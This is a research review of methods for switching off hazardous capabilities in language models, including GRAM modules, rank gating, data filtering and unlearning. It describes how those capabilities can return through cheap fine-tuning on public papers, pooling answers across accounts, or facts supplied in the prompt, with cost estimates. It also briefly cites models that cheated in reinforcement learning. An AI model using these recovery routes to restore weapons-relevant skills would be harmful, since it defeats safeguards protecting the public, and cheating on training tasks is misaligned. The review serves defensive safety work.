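Changes that seem harmless separately can add up like this. Suppose the model prefers the correct answer to a question by a margin of 10, and each of two profiles reduces that margin by 6. Under either profile alone, the margin is 4 and the model still answers correctly, so an accuracy test detects no damage. Under both, the margin is −2 and the answer is wrong. If every question were like this, neither profile would measurably lower accuracy alone, but together they would destroy the whole skill. For this reason, no formula can predict the combined damage from the separate accuracy scores.

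A provider can't approve restrictions one by one and then stack them. In 24 runs on Qwen3, no combination of separately chosen profiles stayed within the perplexity limit. Searching for several restrictions at once did produce some acceptable profiles, but each combination then needs its own search and tests. The number of possible combinations grows from seven with three domains to more than a million with twenty.

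The search found no acceptable cybersecurity profile on either model. The least damaging candidate on Qwen3 exceeded the perplexity limit and, on the held-out questions, removed biology and chemistry knowledge but no cybersecurity knowledge. Cybersecurity may still be separable from general ability. Qwen3 answered fewer cybersecurity questions correctly to begin with, and among the questions it had answered correctly, cybersecurity was about as easy to suppress as biology. The method also changes only MLP tables and can only drop terms from the end of a fixed order, so it may not reach the relevant knowledge.

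Rank gating is attractive because it takes little compute. The whole procedure took about 45 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for one model, and adding a new kind of user requires a search but no retraining. On current evidence, though, it is too weak to keep hazardous knowledge from anyone.

### Several modules at once

Restrictions should be easier to combine in GRAM than with a rank gate, which turns off part of the tables that every subject uses and turns off more of them with each added restriction. Turning off all of GRAM's modules leaves the core, which trained without the modules on most of the ordinary text.

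As a harder test of GRAM, Roland and colleagues compared a model with only its virology module on against the same model with all four modules on. GRAM predicted virology text about equally well in both cases. With LoRA, adding all four adapters together made the model worse in every category, including ordinary text. The GRAM result surprised the researchers because the model had never trained with all its modules active. They have no clear explanation for it. It may help that GRAM's core keeps learning alongside the modules, while a LoRA adapter is trained on a frozen base. That could explain why the core works with one module on, but not why it still works with all four.

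Adapters may interfere because they change the same weights in overlapping ways. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PermDoRA*, using a system that merges the adapters each user is allowed to use. A merging method designed to preserve the direction of each adapter's changes did no better than plain averaging, and the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of a merged model's performance. This evidence is weak, however, because the merged models answered only about 1% of the test questions correctly, so a difference between methods would have been hard to detect.

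GRAM can also hold more than four modules. In the children's stories, Roland and colleagues divided a fixed amount of special text among 4 to 20 topics, each with its own module. The model still performed nearly as well as an ordinary model on topics whose modules were on. Its performance on topics whose modules were off rose only modestly as the number of modules grew.

All these GRAM tests measured how well the model predicts text from one domain at a time, so they don't show whether the virology and code modules can work together on a problem that needs both, such as writing software to analyse viral genomes. Customers who pay for two modules will want to know this, as will anyone assessing how the pair could be misused.

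### When users pool their answers

Suppose a vaccine laboratory has a model with virology capabilities and a security company has one with cybersecurity capabilities. If their employees share answers, the group has both capabilities, although neither organisation's model does. Vanagas and colleagues prove more generally that a group that sends each question to its best-equipped member can do at least as well in every domain as any of its members.

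Any scheme that gives different people different skills, including filters and separately trained models, can keep a skill from a group only by keeping it from every member. If one member has access to virology, they can pass answers to the others who are restricted, so approving a laboratory means trusting anyone its staff might share answers with.

With rank gating, even that may not be enough. Two users may both lack permission for biology but have different profiles, one lowered at the first coordinate and the other at the second. Their join is then the full model. Similarly, on Qwen3, the biology and cybersecurity profiles each lowered the biology score by 3.8 points, but their join didn't lower it at all because the two profiles changed different tables. Two real users would not automatically recover all the lost answers, since they would have to work out who was right when they disagreed.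 Still, the provider would need to test the join or give all users without permission for biology the same restriction. GRAM does the latter by design, because all users without virology lack the same module. Pooling their answers can't restore the module, though it may help them use more of the knowledge in the core.

The join is also not a firm upper limit on what a group can do, because the proof only covers a group that passes each question to one member and uses the answer. People who break a problem into parts, or put one model's answer into another model's prompt, may get further than any single profile suggests.

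Pooling also limits the benefit of narrowly tailored profiles. These profiles reduce the damage from one stolen account, but someone who controls several accounts, or buys answers from other customers, can combine the skills available to each. A provider can look for accounts that seem to be cooperating, but it can't see what its customers get from other companies' models or from open models running on their own computers.

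## Does turning a module off remove the skill, and what does it cost?

Turning off a GRAM module leaves the model about as weak in that domain as a model that never trained on the domain's text. Roland and colleagues found this at every size they tested, up to 5 billion parameters. That is a good result for a method that needs only one training run. But a model that never trained on virology papers can still contain a fair amount of virology knowledge. Nearly all the published figures are compute ratios, which don't directly show how much.

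### How to read a compute ratio

The compute ratio compares the tested model with a normal model of the same size that trained on everything, including the hazardous text. While the normal model was training, the researchers measured its loss on each domain about 100 times and fitted a curve to the results:

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, L(s) is the loss after that many steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants that fit the curve to the domain. Reading the curve backwards, written L⁻¹, turns a loss into the number of steps the normal model needed to reach it. The ratio is then:

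compute ratio = L⁻¹(tested model's loss) ÷ L⁻¹(normal model's final loss)

Suppose the normal model trains for 20,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 3.71 on virology text. The tested model, with its virology module off, has a loss of 3.91, which the normal model reached after 12,000 steps. The ratio is 12,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.60, so the tested model predicts virology text as well as the normal model did after 60% of its training.

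In this invented example, the two losses differ by only 5%. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a small gap near the end can take a lot of compute to close. The ratio accounts for this, which makes domains and model sizes easier to compare. It doesn't measure the share of knowledge that remains, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that the model has lost 40% of its virology knowledge or would get 40% of a virology exam wrong.

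The ideal score for a domain that is off would be 0, but in the 800-million-parameter experiment, even models trained with data filtering averaged 0.53 on the domains they had never been taught. They had still trained on web pages, code and general scientific papers, which contain much of what helps to predict a virology paper, from ordinary English to the layout of a results section. When Roland and colleagues write that GRAM matches data filtering, they mean that turning off a module works about as well as never teaching the domain, not that the model knows nothing about it.

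### Stories without aliens

The simplest experiment used the two million children's stories described earlier, each labeled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues trained a GRAM model of 26 million parameters with a module for each of the four special topics: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They compared it with five filtered models, one trained on only the other 44 topics and four trained on those 44 plus one special topic each. They trained every model three times to see how much the results varied by chance.

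With only the alien module on, GRAM scored 0.99 on alien stories, the same as the filtered model trained on them. On deadline stories, whose module was off, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model scored 0.65. Across all the profiles, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics that were switched on, and the filtered models averaged 0.96.

In one story prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise outside his home. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small, glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, the story was still fluent but had no alien, and Samuel instead saw tiny robots working in the fields.

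For some topics, turning the module off removed very little skill. In Roland and colleagues' detailed scores, GRAM scored 0.93 on stories about bygone eras with the module on and between 0.90 and 0.91 with it off. Filtered models that had never trained on such stories did equally well, presumably because they had learned almost everything they needed from the other 44 topics. The paper's statement that scores on forgotten topics drop "well below" the normal model's is true of deadlines and aliens, but hardly of bygone eras.

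### Four hazardous domains

The 800-million-parameter experiment used about 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each hazardous domain. The virology, cybersecurity and nuclear text came mostly from research papers, and the programming language Lisp served as the specialised code. Roland and colleagues included general scientific papers in the core's training text so that a low virology score would reflect a lack of virology knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with the format of research papers.

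| Method | Training runs for five profiles | General text | Domains on | Domains off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 5 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| GRAM | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| LoRA adapters | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

GRAM and LoRA appear to beat filtering on the domains that were on, which is odd because filtering is supposed to be the gold standard. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefits from training on all four domains because learning carries over between them. The training set-up probably matters too. GRAM trained on the hazardous text at three or four times its natural rate. The filtered models also used the older batch-splitting procedure, which by itself lowered a normal model's score on hazardous domains from 1.00 to 0.76 in a separate test at 200 million parameters. Filtering's score of 0.82 therefore probably understates what it can do.

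Scores for domains that were off varied widely. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity score means that GRAM predicted cybersecurity papers as well as a normal model did three-quarters of the way through training. Lisp looks unlike most other programming languages, and the general text contained none of it, so the core could learn it only from the Lisp batches that were allowed to update the core. Cybersecurity papers share much more with general writing about computers. The LoRA system, whose base model never trained on the hazardous text, still scored 0.72 on cybersecurity and 0.60 on nuclear physics. Most of the remaining skill must therefore come from general text, and only a little from hazardous knowledge that leaked into GRAM's core.

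These figures also give a rough score for virology with its own module off. If each domain scores about the same in every profile that excludes it, an average of 0.543 over four domains means a total of 2.17. Subtracting the three scores above leaves about 0.7 for virology. The score with the module on is 0.98, so the module makes a real difference, but the core alone is still quite useful on a virology paper.

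Two further checks support the idea that the module holds the specialist part of the skill. In the first, the researchers turned one module up gradually by multiplying its output by numbers between 0 and 1. The score in its domain rose steadily to about the normal level, while the score on general text stayed flat. In the second, they looked at single sentences and found that turning a module off made technical words such as "latency" and "scission" harder to predict but barely affected the ordinary words around them. This second check is weaker because they had chosen the sentences as illustrations.

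### Larger models

Roland and colleagues then trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training text in proportion, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. Hazardous text stayed at 1% of the general text. The table covers five of these sizes, for the profile with only virology on.

| Parameters | GRAM, domains off | Filtering, domains off | GRAM, virology on | Filtering, virology on |
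|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 200 million | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.51 | 1.01 |

The researchers are optimistic mainly because of the falling scores in the "off" columns. They suspect that a small model improves on virology or nuclear physics mostly by learning general English, which the core learns anyway. A larger model already knows general English, so more of its progress comes from specialist text that the restricted model doesn't get. If this is right, separation should become more effective as models grow.

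Roland and colleagues attribute the anomalous 1.51 to the excessive sampling of virology text described earlier. They believe the right settings would bring the score close to filtering's, and they marked their guess on the chart with a dotted line. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters, so nobody knows how much those results would vary between training runs.

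The table also doesn't show the effect of removing virology, although Roland and colleagues write on their project page that bigger models fall further behind on virology when that capability is removed. Virology was on in these results, and the "off" columns average the other three domains. One of those is Lisp, which was already close to zero at 800 million parameters and pulls the average down. Even if the Lisp score were exactly zero at 5 billion parameters, nuclear physics and cybersecurity would still average 0.63.

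Roland and colleagues note that larger models have a lower compute ratio but are still better, in absolute terms, at the domains that are off. The ratio falls because the normal model improves even faster. A company could therefore see its ratio improve with every new model while the restricted version it offers to the public became more capable of helping with a weapon. To decide whether that version is safe to release, the company would have to test what it can do rather than rely on the compute ratio.

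### When the labels are wrong

All the results so far assume that every hazardous document is labeled correctly. In a test of 400-million-parameter models with half of the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60 with all four domains off, while filtering and LoRA each scored 0.85.

Going by the experiment's proportions, the filtered model trained on about 10 million unlabelled tokens from each domain, half of what a normal model gets. That was enough to bring it to 0.85, so halving the hazardous text reduced the skill by much less than half. This is a serious problem for a developer who relies on filtering, because any automatic classifier will miss some documents, and GRAM offers a second line of defence.

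The test has two limits besides the random choice of labels to remove. General performance was slightly lower with GRAM (0.96) than with filtering (0.99). Roland and colleagues also report results only with every module off, so they give no score for the much smaller modules used in this test when they are on. That score would matter to a developer who wants to sell the skill to vetted laboratories, though not to one who wants to delete it for good.

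Shilov and colleagues studied labelling errors more systematically with SGTM, GRAM's predecessor. They trained models on English and Spanish stories and varied the share of Spanish text that the labels missed. They define leakage as the number of Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much Spanish as the SGTM model retains, divided by the number of Spanish tokens the labels missed. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from any Spanish text the filter misses. In the largest SGTM model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when the labels missed up to 40% of the Spanish. Leakage was lower in larger models, but they ranged only from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

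The drawback of SGTM was weaker English. When the labels missed 1% of the Spanish, its English was about as good as a filtered model's 80% of the way through training. Across a wide range of error rates, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering whenever the classifier missed any, but its English lagged furthest behind when the classifier was accurate. A developer with a nearly perfect classifier would therefore do better to filter.

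The Wikipedia experiment used a real classifier, with real mistakes, to remove biology from a model of 254 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak one left out articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed the results as the share of a normal model's training compute that each method in effect lost:

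- **Biology:** SGTM lost 99%, and the two filters lost 95% and 96%.
- **Medicine, chemistry and the environment:** the weak filter lost 7%, SGTM 38% and the strict filter 67%.
- **General knowledge:** SGTM lost 5%. The weak and strict filters gained 10% and 15%, because they spent the same compute on more general articles.

SGTM thus removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to neighbouring subjects. The result was the same when the researchers removed military topics instead. The percentages cannot be compared with GRAM's ratios, because Shilov and colleagues derived them from models of several sizes, while GRAM's ratios come from one model's progress through training. They also warn that the very high figures for biology partly reflect their experiment's design.

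Losing 38% of the training on medicine would be a serious drawback in a health assistant. GRAM may have a similar problem. Roland and colleagues report a single average score for all general text, which covers web pages, code and scientific papers, and that average could easily hide a loss in ordinary biology or medicine.

### What the switch costs

GRAM's largest saving is in training, where one run replaces the five needed for the profiles tested, or the sixteen needed for every combination. But a developer who wants two versions, one for the public and one for vetted users, saves only one run out of two. LoRA offers the same saving, so GRAM's advantage over LoRA depends on how well it combines modules and handles missing labels. Roland and colleagues tested these in one experiment each.

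The general model becomes slightly weaker. Anthropic writes that removing the hazardous skills did not degrade general performance, which is nearly right. GRAM scored 0.01 to 0.03 lower than data filtering on general text at all seven model sizes. At 5 billion parameters it scored 0.96, which is like losing 4% of a normal model's training run. For a $500 million run, that is about $20 million, although better settings might recover some of the loss.

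Serving also takes more compute. Each active module adds about 10% to the parameters in use in the MLP blocks, so a customer with all four modules on uses about 40% more of these parameters. At 800 million parameters, the modules make the whole file about a quarter larger, whichever are on. This is still much cheaper than running five separate models, especially if some of those models would have few customers.

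The engineering may be the greater obstacle. A developer has to label the training text by domain, route the batches across thousands of chips, keep separate optimisers and choose the right settings before an expensive training run begins. This can easily go wrong, as it did when the batch-splitting problem weakened the modules in most of the researchers' own experiments. Roland and colleagues concede that companies may prefer to avoid the added complexity.

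Filters are easier to correct than modules, as Anthropic showed when it loosened Fable 5's biology filters. Changing what a module covers would mean retraining the model, and a hazardous domain that nobody anticipated stays in the core until the next training run.

Removing the skill from a finished model would avoid most of these drawbacks, if it worked. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) used existing methods to try to remove harmless skills, such as recalling facts and running code, from public models with up to 8 billion parameters. No method both removed a skill in a way that withstood attempts to restore it and left neighbouring skills intact. For now, a developer who wants a removable skill has to plan for it before pretraining.

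### What nobody has tested

GRAM has so far produced only raw text predictors. A commercial model also goes through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Roland and colleagues don't know whether these stages would strengthen the separation or weaken it. If the fine-tuning examples included virology and training on them updated the core, the core might learn the virology that GRAM had kept out of it.

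*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applied gradient routing during reinforcement learning in its experiments on cheating. Removing the set-aside weights afterwards reduced or stopped the cheating without undoing the models' progress at their tasks. But the experiments started from finished models and isolated a bad habit rather than a field of knowledge, so they don't show that a virology module would survive the same training.

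No one has tested GRAM on real tasks either. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predict text, which they argue is usually a strong guide to performance on tasks. It is a less certain guide to danger, because a few crucial facts might make a large difference to someone building a weapon but hardly change the average loss over millions of words. Results can also depend on how a question is asked. Some of the models that Proud and Fram had tried to make forget a fact refused to answer direct questions about it, but still picked the true answer from a list.

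Data filtering has been tested more directly. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This cut the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third while preserving useful skills. If GRAM matches filtering as closely on tasks as it does on text, it should have a similar effect, leaving about two-thirds of that margin.

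The final gap is scale, since the largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters and Roland and colleagues have not checked whether their trends continue in frontier models. There is some reason to hope they do, because GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering over a hundredfold range of model sizes, and SGTM leaked less as models grew. But frontier models are much better at working things out from general knowledge, so tests on a 5-billion-parameter text predictor offer little evidence about how much hazardous virology a frontier model could reconstruct with the module off.

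## How easily does fine-tuning bring the skill back?

An attacker who wants a disabled skill back can reconnect the original module or retrain the core. Reconnecting restores the skill at once, but the attacker needs a copy of the module. Without one, the attacker has to retrain the core on hazardous text. Researchers have begun to measure how much text, computing power and expertise this takes.

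### GRAM's recovery test

Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each restricted model on 512 passages from a domain it was supposed to lack. These held about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the text that the 800-million-parameter GRAM model had for each domain. The simulated attacker could train on them up to 200 times, and the researchers recorded the model's best score on other text from the same domain.

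The researchers ran the same fine-tuning attack on filtered models, on LoRA adapters and on an unlearning method called MaxEnt. MaxEnt starts from a finished model with every skill and trains it to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text while still predicting other text well. At 800 million parameters, MaxEnt seemed to remove the skills very effectively, but fine-tuning then brought them almost back to normal. GRAM, LoRA and filtering resisted the attack much better.

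The children's-story experiment showed the same pattern with a smaller attack of 128 passages per topic. The scores are compute ratios, so a normal model scores 1.

| Method | Topics off | After fine-tuning | Share of the gap to a normal model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| LoRA adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

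A filtered model has no hidden knowledge of the missing topics, so its improvement during fine-tuning must come from new learning. GRAM improved by about the same amount, which suggests that its core held little hidden knowledge, even though 30% of the special-topic batches had updated the core. LoRA scored lower, but this is less impressive because that model was also weaker on ordinary stories.

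GRAM's resistance to fine-tuning depends on its settings. When Roland and colleagues let every special-topic batch update the core, fine-tuning raised the score to 0.97, close to the MaxEnt result. A developer who lets more of these batches update the core to get a better general model also makes the skill easier to recover.

The attack was less effective on larger models. In their blog post, Roland and colleagues present this as robustness improving with scale, but the attack used the same amount of text for every model while the models and their training text grew. By the experiment's proportions, half a million tokens was about 22% of each domain's text for the 50-million-parameter model and 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter one. A real attacker would have good reason to use more text against a more capable model. The paper says its test represents a limited adversary, and its results don't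 show how much effort a determined attack would require.

### Why unlearned skills come back

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each of their Wikipedia models on equal parts biology and other text, and counted the steps until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. After unlearning with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal response to hazardous text, this took 50 steps and 13 million tokens of biology. After SGTM, it took 350 steps and 92 million tokens. The strictly filtered model also needed 350 steps, and the weakly filtered one needed 325.

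The SGTM figure is high relative to the amount of original training data. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, or about 137 million tokens, so the attacker needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the normal model had learned from.

SGTM's model was slightly worse at everything, which might have made it slower to relearn biology. To check, Shilov and colleagues attacked filtered models from earlier in training, when their general performance matched SGTM's. SGTM's model still needed about as many steps to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. However, its biology improved faster at first, and the researchers suspect that some of the knowledge had been only superficially erased.

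RMU fails so quickly because the knowledge is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this directly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They gave an attacker some of the facts a model was supposed to have forgotten, chosen so that nobody could infer the rest from them. Fine-tuning on those facts restored 88% of the model's original accuracy on the rest. The training text didn't contain the remaining facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

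*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites several groups, including Łucki and colleagues, that undid unlearning with a few steps of fine-tuning. In the paper's experiments, filtering the training data was ten times more robust to such attacks than a leading unlearning method.

Unlearning usually trains a model to answer as if it lacks certain knowledge, but the model can learn to do this without losing that knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one relearned Korean much faster than the English-only one learned it, so the earlier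 training had left its knowledge of Korean in place.

A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This kind of training, called distillation, copies one model's behaviour into a new model without copying the weights, where the hidden knowledge is.

This suggests a way to make unlearning last: suppress the skill in a finished model, then distil the result into a new one. Lee and colleagues found that this made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as after filtering. They also developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of starting from scratch:

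damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The developer chooses α, which sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β, which scales the noise. The model is unchanged when α is 0 and completely random again when both are 1. The developer then trains the damaged model to copy the undamaged one. More damage removes more of the hidden knowledge but takes more computing power to repair.

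At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining with perfect filtering, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text. However, the main experiments used small models and simple skills such as Korean and multiplication. UNDO at that setting also took 60% to 80% as much compute as retraining, but companies already distil large models into cheaper ones, so they could add an unlearning step first. This would produce a separate restricted model rather than a switch, which may be enough for a developer who needs only a public version and a full one.

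### Larger attacks on filtered models

The strongest evidence on larger language models comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, after removing text related to biological threats from some of the training sets. They then attacked the models with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, about 600 times as much text as Roland and colleagues used per domain. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

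The attack was cheap in absolute terms. The researchers' four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours in total on two H200 chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one run at about $50 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, and treat that as roughly the price of undoing the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not many, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

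O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be the greater obstacle. Their attack used 24,453 documents already collected by the makers of the WMDP benchmark, who reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and test questions. O'Brien's team infers from this that a comparable collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. However, the team notes that nobody has worked out how the quality of the text affects the success of the attack.

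Getting the text needed for fine-tuning is easier when it is public. The virology papers in the GRAM experiments came from Europe PMC, an open repository of biomedical literature. If a module learned only from papers like these, an attacker can download the same papers. Getting the text would be a serious barrier only if the module had learned from unpublished material, such as a laboratory's own records, or if the attacker needed experts to pick out the useful parts.

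Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested fine-tuning on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use these models to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences, which are easy to find because they are mostly in public databases. This restored almost all of the lost performance, with little damage to the models' other skills. The computing cost was under $80 even for the largest model.

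Recovering the skill took more computation in larger models. It took less than 0.5 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters, about 4 to 5 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations). Larger models learned faster from each fine-tuning step, but they had more to learn, so they needed more text overall. Maiwald and colleagues think the computation required could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

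Comparing these fine-tuning runs with pretraining gives a rough idea of what one might cost for a leading model. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. The largest protein model needed at most about 0.4% of its pretraining compute, and the SGTM model needed about 5% of its pretraining tokens, counting the ordinary text in the mixture. For a model that cost $500 million to train, those shares would come to between $300,000 and $25 million, which would deter most individuals but not a government. But the range is too wide, and the models behind it too small, for anyone to rely on this estimate in a release decision.

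### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make a finished model hard to retrain. The best-known method, TAR, trains the model against simulated tampering. O'Brien and colleagues decided against it because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Instead, they tried teaching their filtered models false information about biological threats. This did little to slow relearning, and often raised the models' scores on questions about real threats.

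A deeper problem is that these methods block access to harmful knowledge without removing it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports tests of TAR and a similar method, SEAM. Attacks that involved no fine-tuning got harmful answers 16% to 97% of the time, compared with less than 10% without an attack. The paper concludes that robust safety for open models will require removing the harmful knowledge, which is what deleting a module is meant to do.

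The most promising recent result comes from intervening earlier. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training text, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to fine-tune each model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

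| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the larger size, the attack took 20 times as many resources against suppression as against filtering alone, but only 1.5 times as many against unlearning. Suppression's advantage grew with each increase in model size. The suppressed model had slightly worse general knowledge and somewhat worse knowledge of biology, though token filtering and RMU harmed biology more.

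Suppression multiplies the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to bring the skill back by 20, but the resulting 2 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

All the figures in the table are far below the 92 million tokens in the SGTM experiment, probably because of the target the attacker had to reach. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, while the attacker used research papers for both training and testing, so much of the catching up may have come from learning the style of research papers. Recovery figures from different experiments are therefore hard to compare, and a developer who quotes one should say what the attacker had to achieve.

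These experiments also gave conflicting results about scale. For plain document filtering, Glarou and Jaggi's attacker needed slightly less text against the larger model, whereas Maiwald and colleagues' attacker needed more. Training on each token takes more compute in a larger model, so the total compute rose in both cases. But no settled law lets a company use experiments on small models to predict what an attacker would need against a frontier model.

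GRAM's core learns from up to half of the hazardous batches, which is nearly the opposite of suppression. A developer could in principle stop those updates and add suppression steps to the core. It is unclear whether the module would still work well when switched on, because it relies on the core for much of its ability to process hazardous text.

### Users, customers and weight holders

A user who can only query a model can't run these fine-tuning attacks, but the results are still evidence of what the weights contain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the internal machinery for the skill. A clever prompt is then unlikely to draw the skill out, though it might supply some of the missing knowledge.

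A fine-tuning customer can change the weights, but the provider sees the training text. With a filtered model or a well-separated module, the customer has to upload enough hazardous text to teach the subject, which gives the provider plenty to detect. Unlearning gives much weaker protection. Deeb and Roger's result implies that a customer could upload a few relevant facts and recover many others that were not in the upload.

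Customers can also undo a safeguard by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models learned nothing measurable about biological threats, but circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text, quickly stopped working. Roland and colleagues haven't run this test on GRAM. A company that planned to offer fine-tuning on a GRAM model would need to run it, and to make sure that its training software kept off any modules the customer wasn't authorised to use.

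Someone who has the model's weights faces none of these checks and can try again after every failure. If they have no copy of the module, the remaining barriers are getting hazardous text, knowing how to train on it, and paying for computing, which has so far cost under $100 in the published attacks on mid-sized models.

### Releasing the weights without the modules

Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the hazardous modules and publish the rest as a model with "purely beneficial capabilities". Open models are useful because outside researchers can study them in detail, users can run them privately, and control over AI is less concentrated in a few companies.

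The best argument for deleting a module is that the alternatives are weak. Developers already publish open models, and very little fine-tuning can undo refusal training or unlearning. Removing a skill during pretraining has held up better than either in every comparison described here. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the makers of two well-known open biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, took this approach by leaving viral data out of their training sets. Deleting a module should have a similar effect, and may work better where the labels are incomplete.

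The case against releasing the weights starts from the fact that a release is permanent. A company can tighten a filter within hours of discovering a problem, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Before a release, it would therefore have to be confident that the model will resist attacks nobody has tried yet. Resistance to fine-tuning is still an unsolved problem, and it takes up much of the agenda in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). None of the defences in *Deep Ignorance* survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with relevant text in the prompt, which anyone who has the weights can do.

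The evidence for GRAM is too limited to support such confidence. Roland and colleagues tested only the small attack described above, on language models far smaller than a leading model. GRAM also doesn't provide the assurance that filtering does that the core was never exposed to the hazardous text.

Deleting a skill protects very little if another open model of similar ability already has it, because an attacker will use that model instead. Deletion matters most for a model well ahead of other open ones, where a mistake would also do the most damage.

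On present evidence, deleting the modules is a good precaution for a model the developer would be willing to release anyway, but it is not enough to make an otherwise unacceptable release safe. Before publishing a model with its modules deleted, the developer should have an expert team try to restore the skill, using the budget and training text a serious attacker could obtain, and then test the retrained model on dangerous tasks. If the retrained model is too dangerous to publish, the developer should not publish the version with deleted modules either.

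## Can the skill return while the module stays off and the weights stay fixed?

Even without fine-tuning, a model can use knowledge that is not in its weights. A user can paste the missing facts into the prompt, or a search tool can fetch them. A model that reasons well may be able to work some of them out. Some dangerous skills may also remain largely intact when the module is off, because they consist mostly of abilities the core needs for ordinary work. A user who can only send queries can take advantage of all of this, so it matters even to a company that keeps its weights private.

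### Supplying the missing facts

Turning off a virology module removes the model's stored knowledge of virology, but the model can still use virology information in its context window, which is the text it can consider at one time. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. The models had little stored knowledge of biological threats, but they could use such information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Circuit breaking gave some protection because it acts on hazardous text from any source. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that developers need several layers of defence.

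A GRAM model with its virology module off should have the same weakness, because GRAM is meant to reproduce a filtered model. Its core may even process virology papers more easily than a filtered model would, because it learned from up to half of the virology batches.

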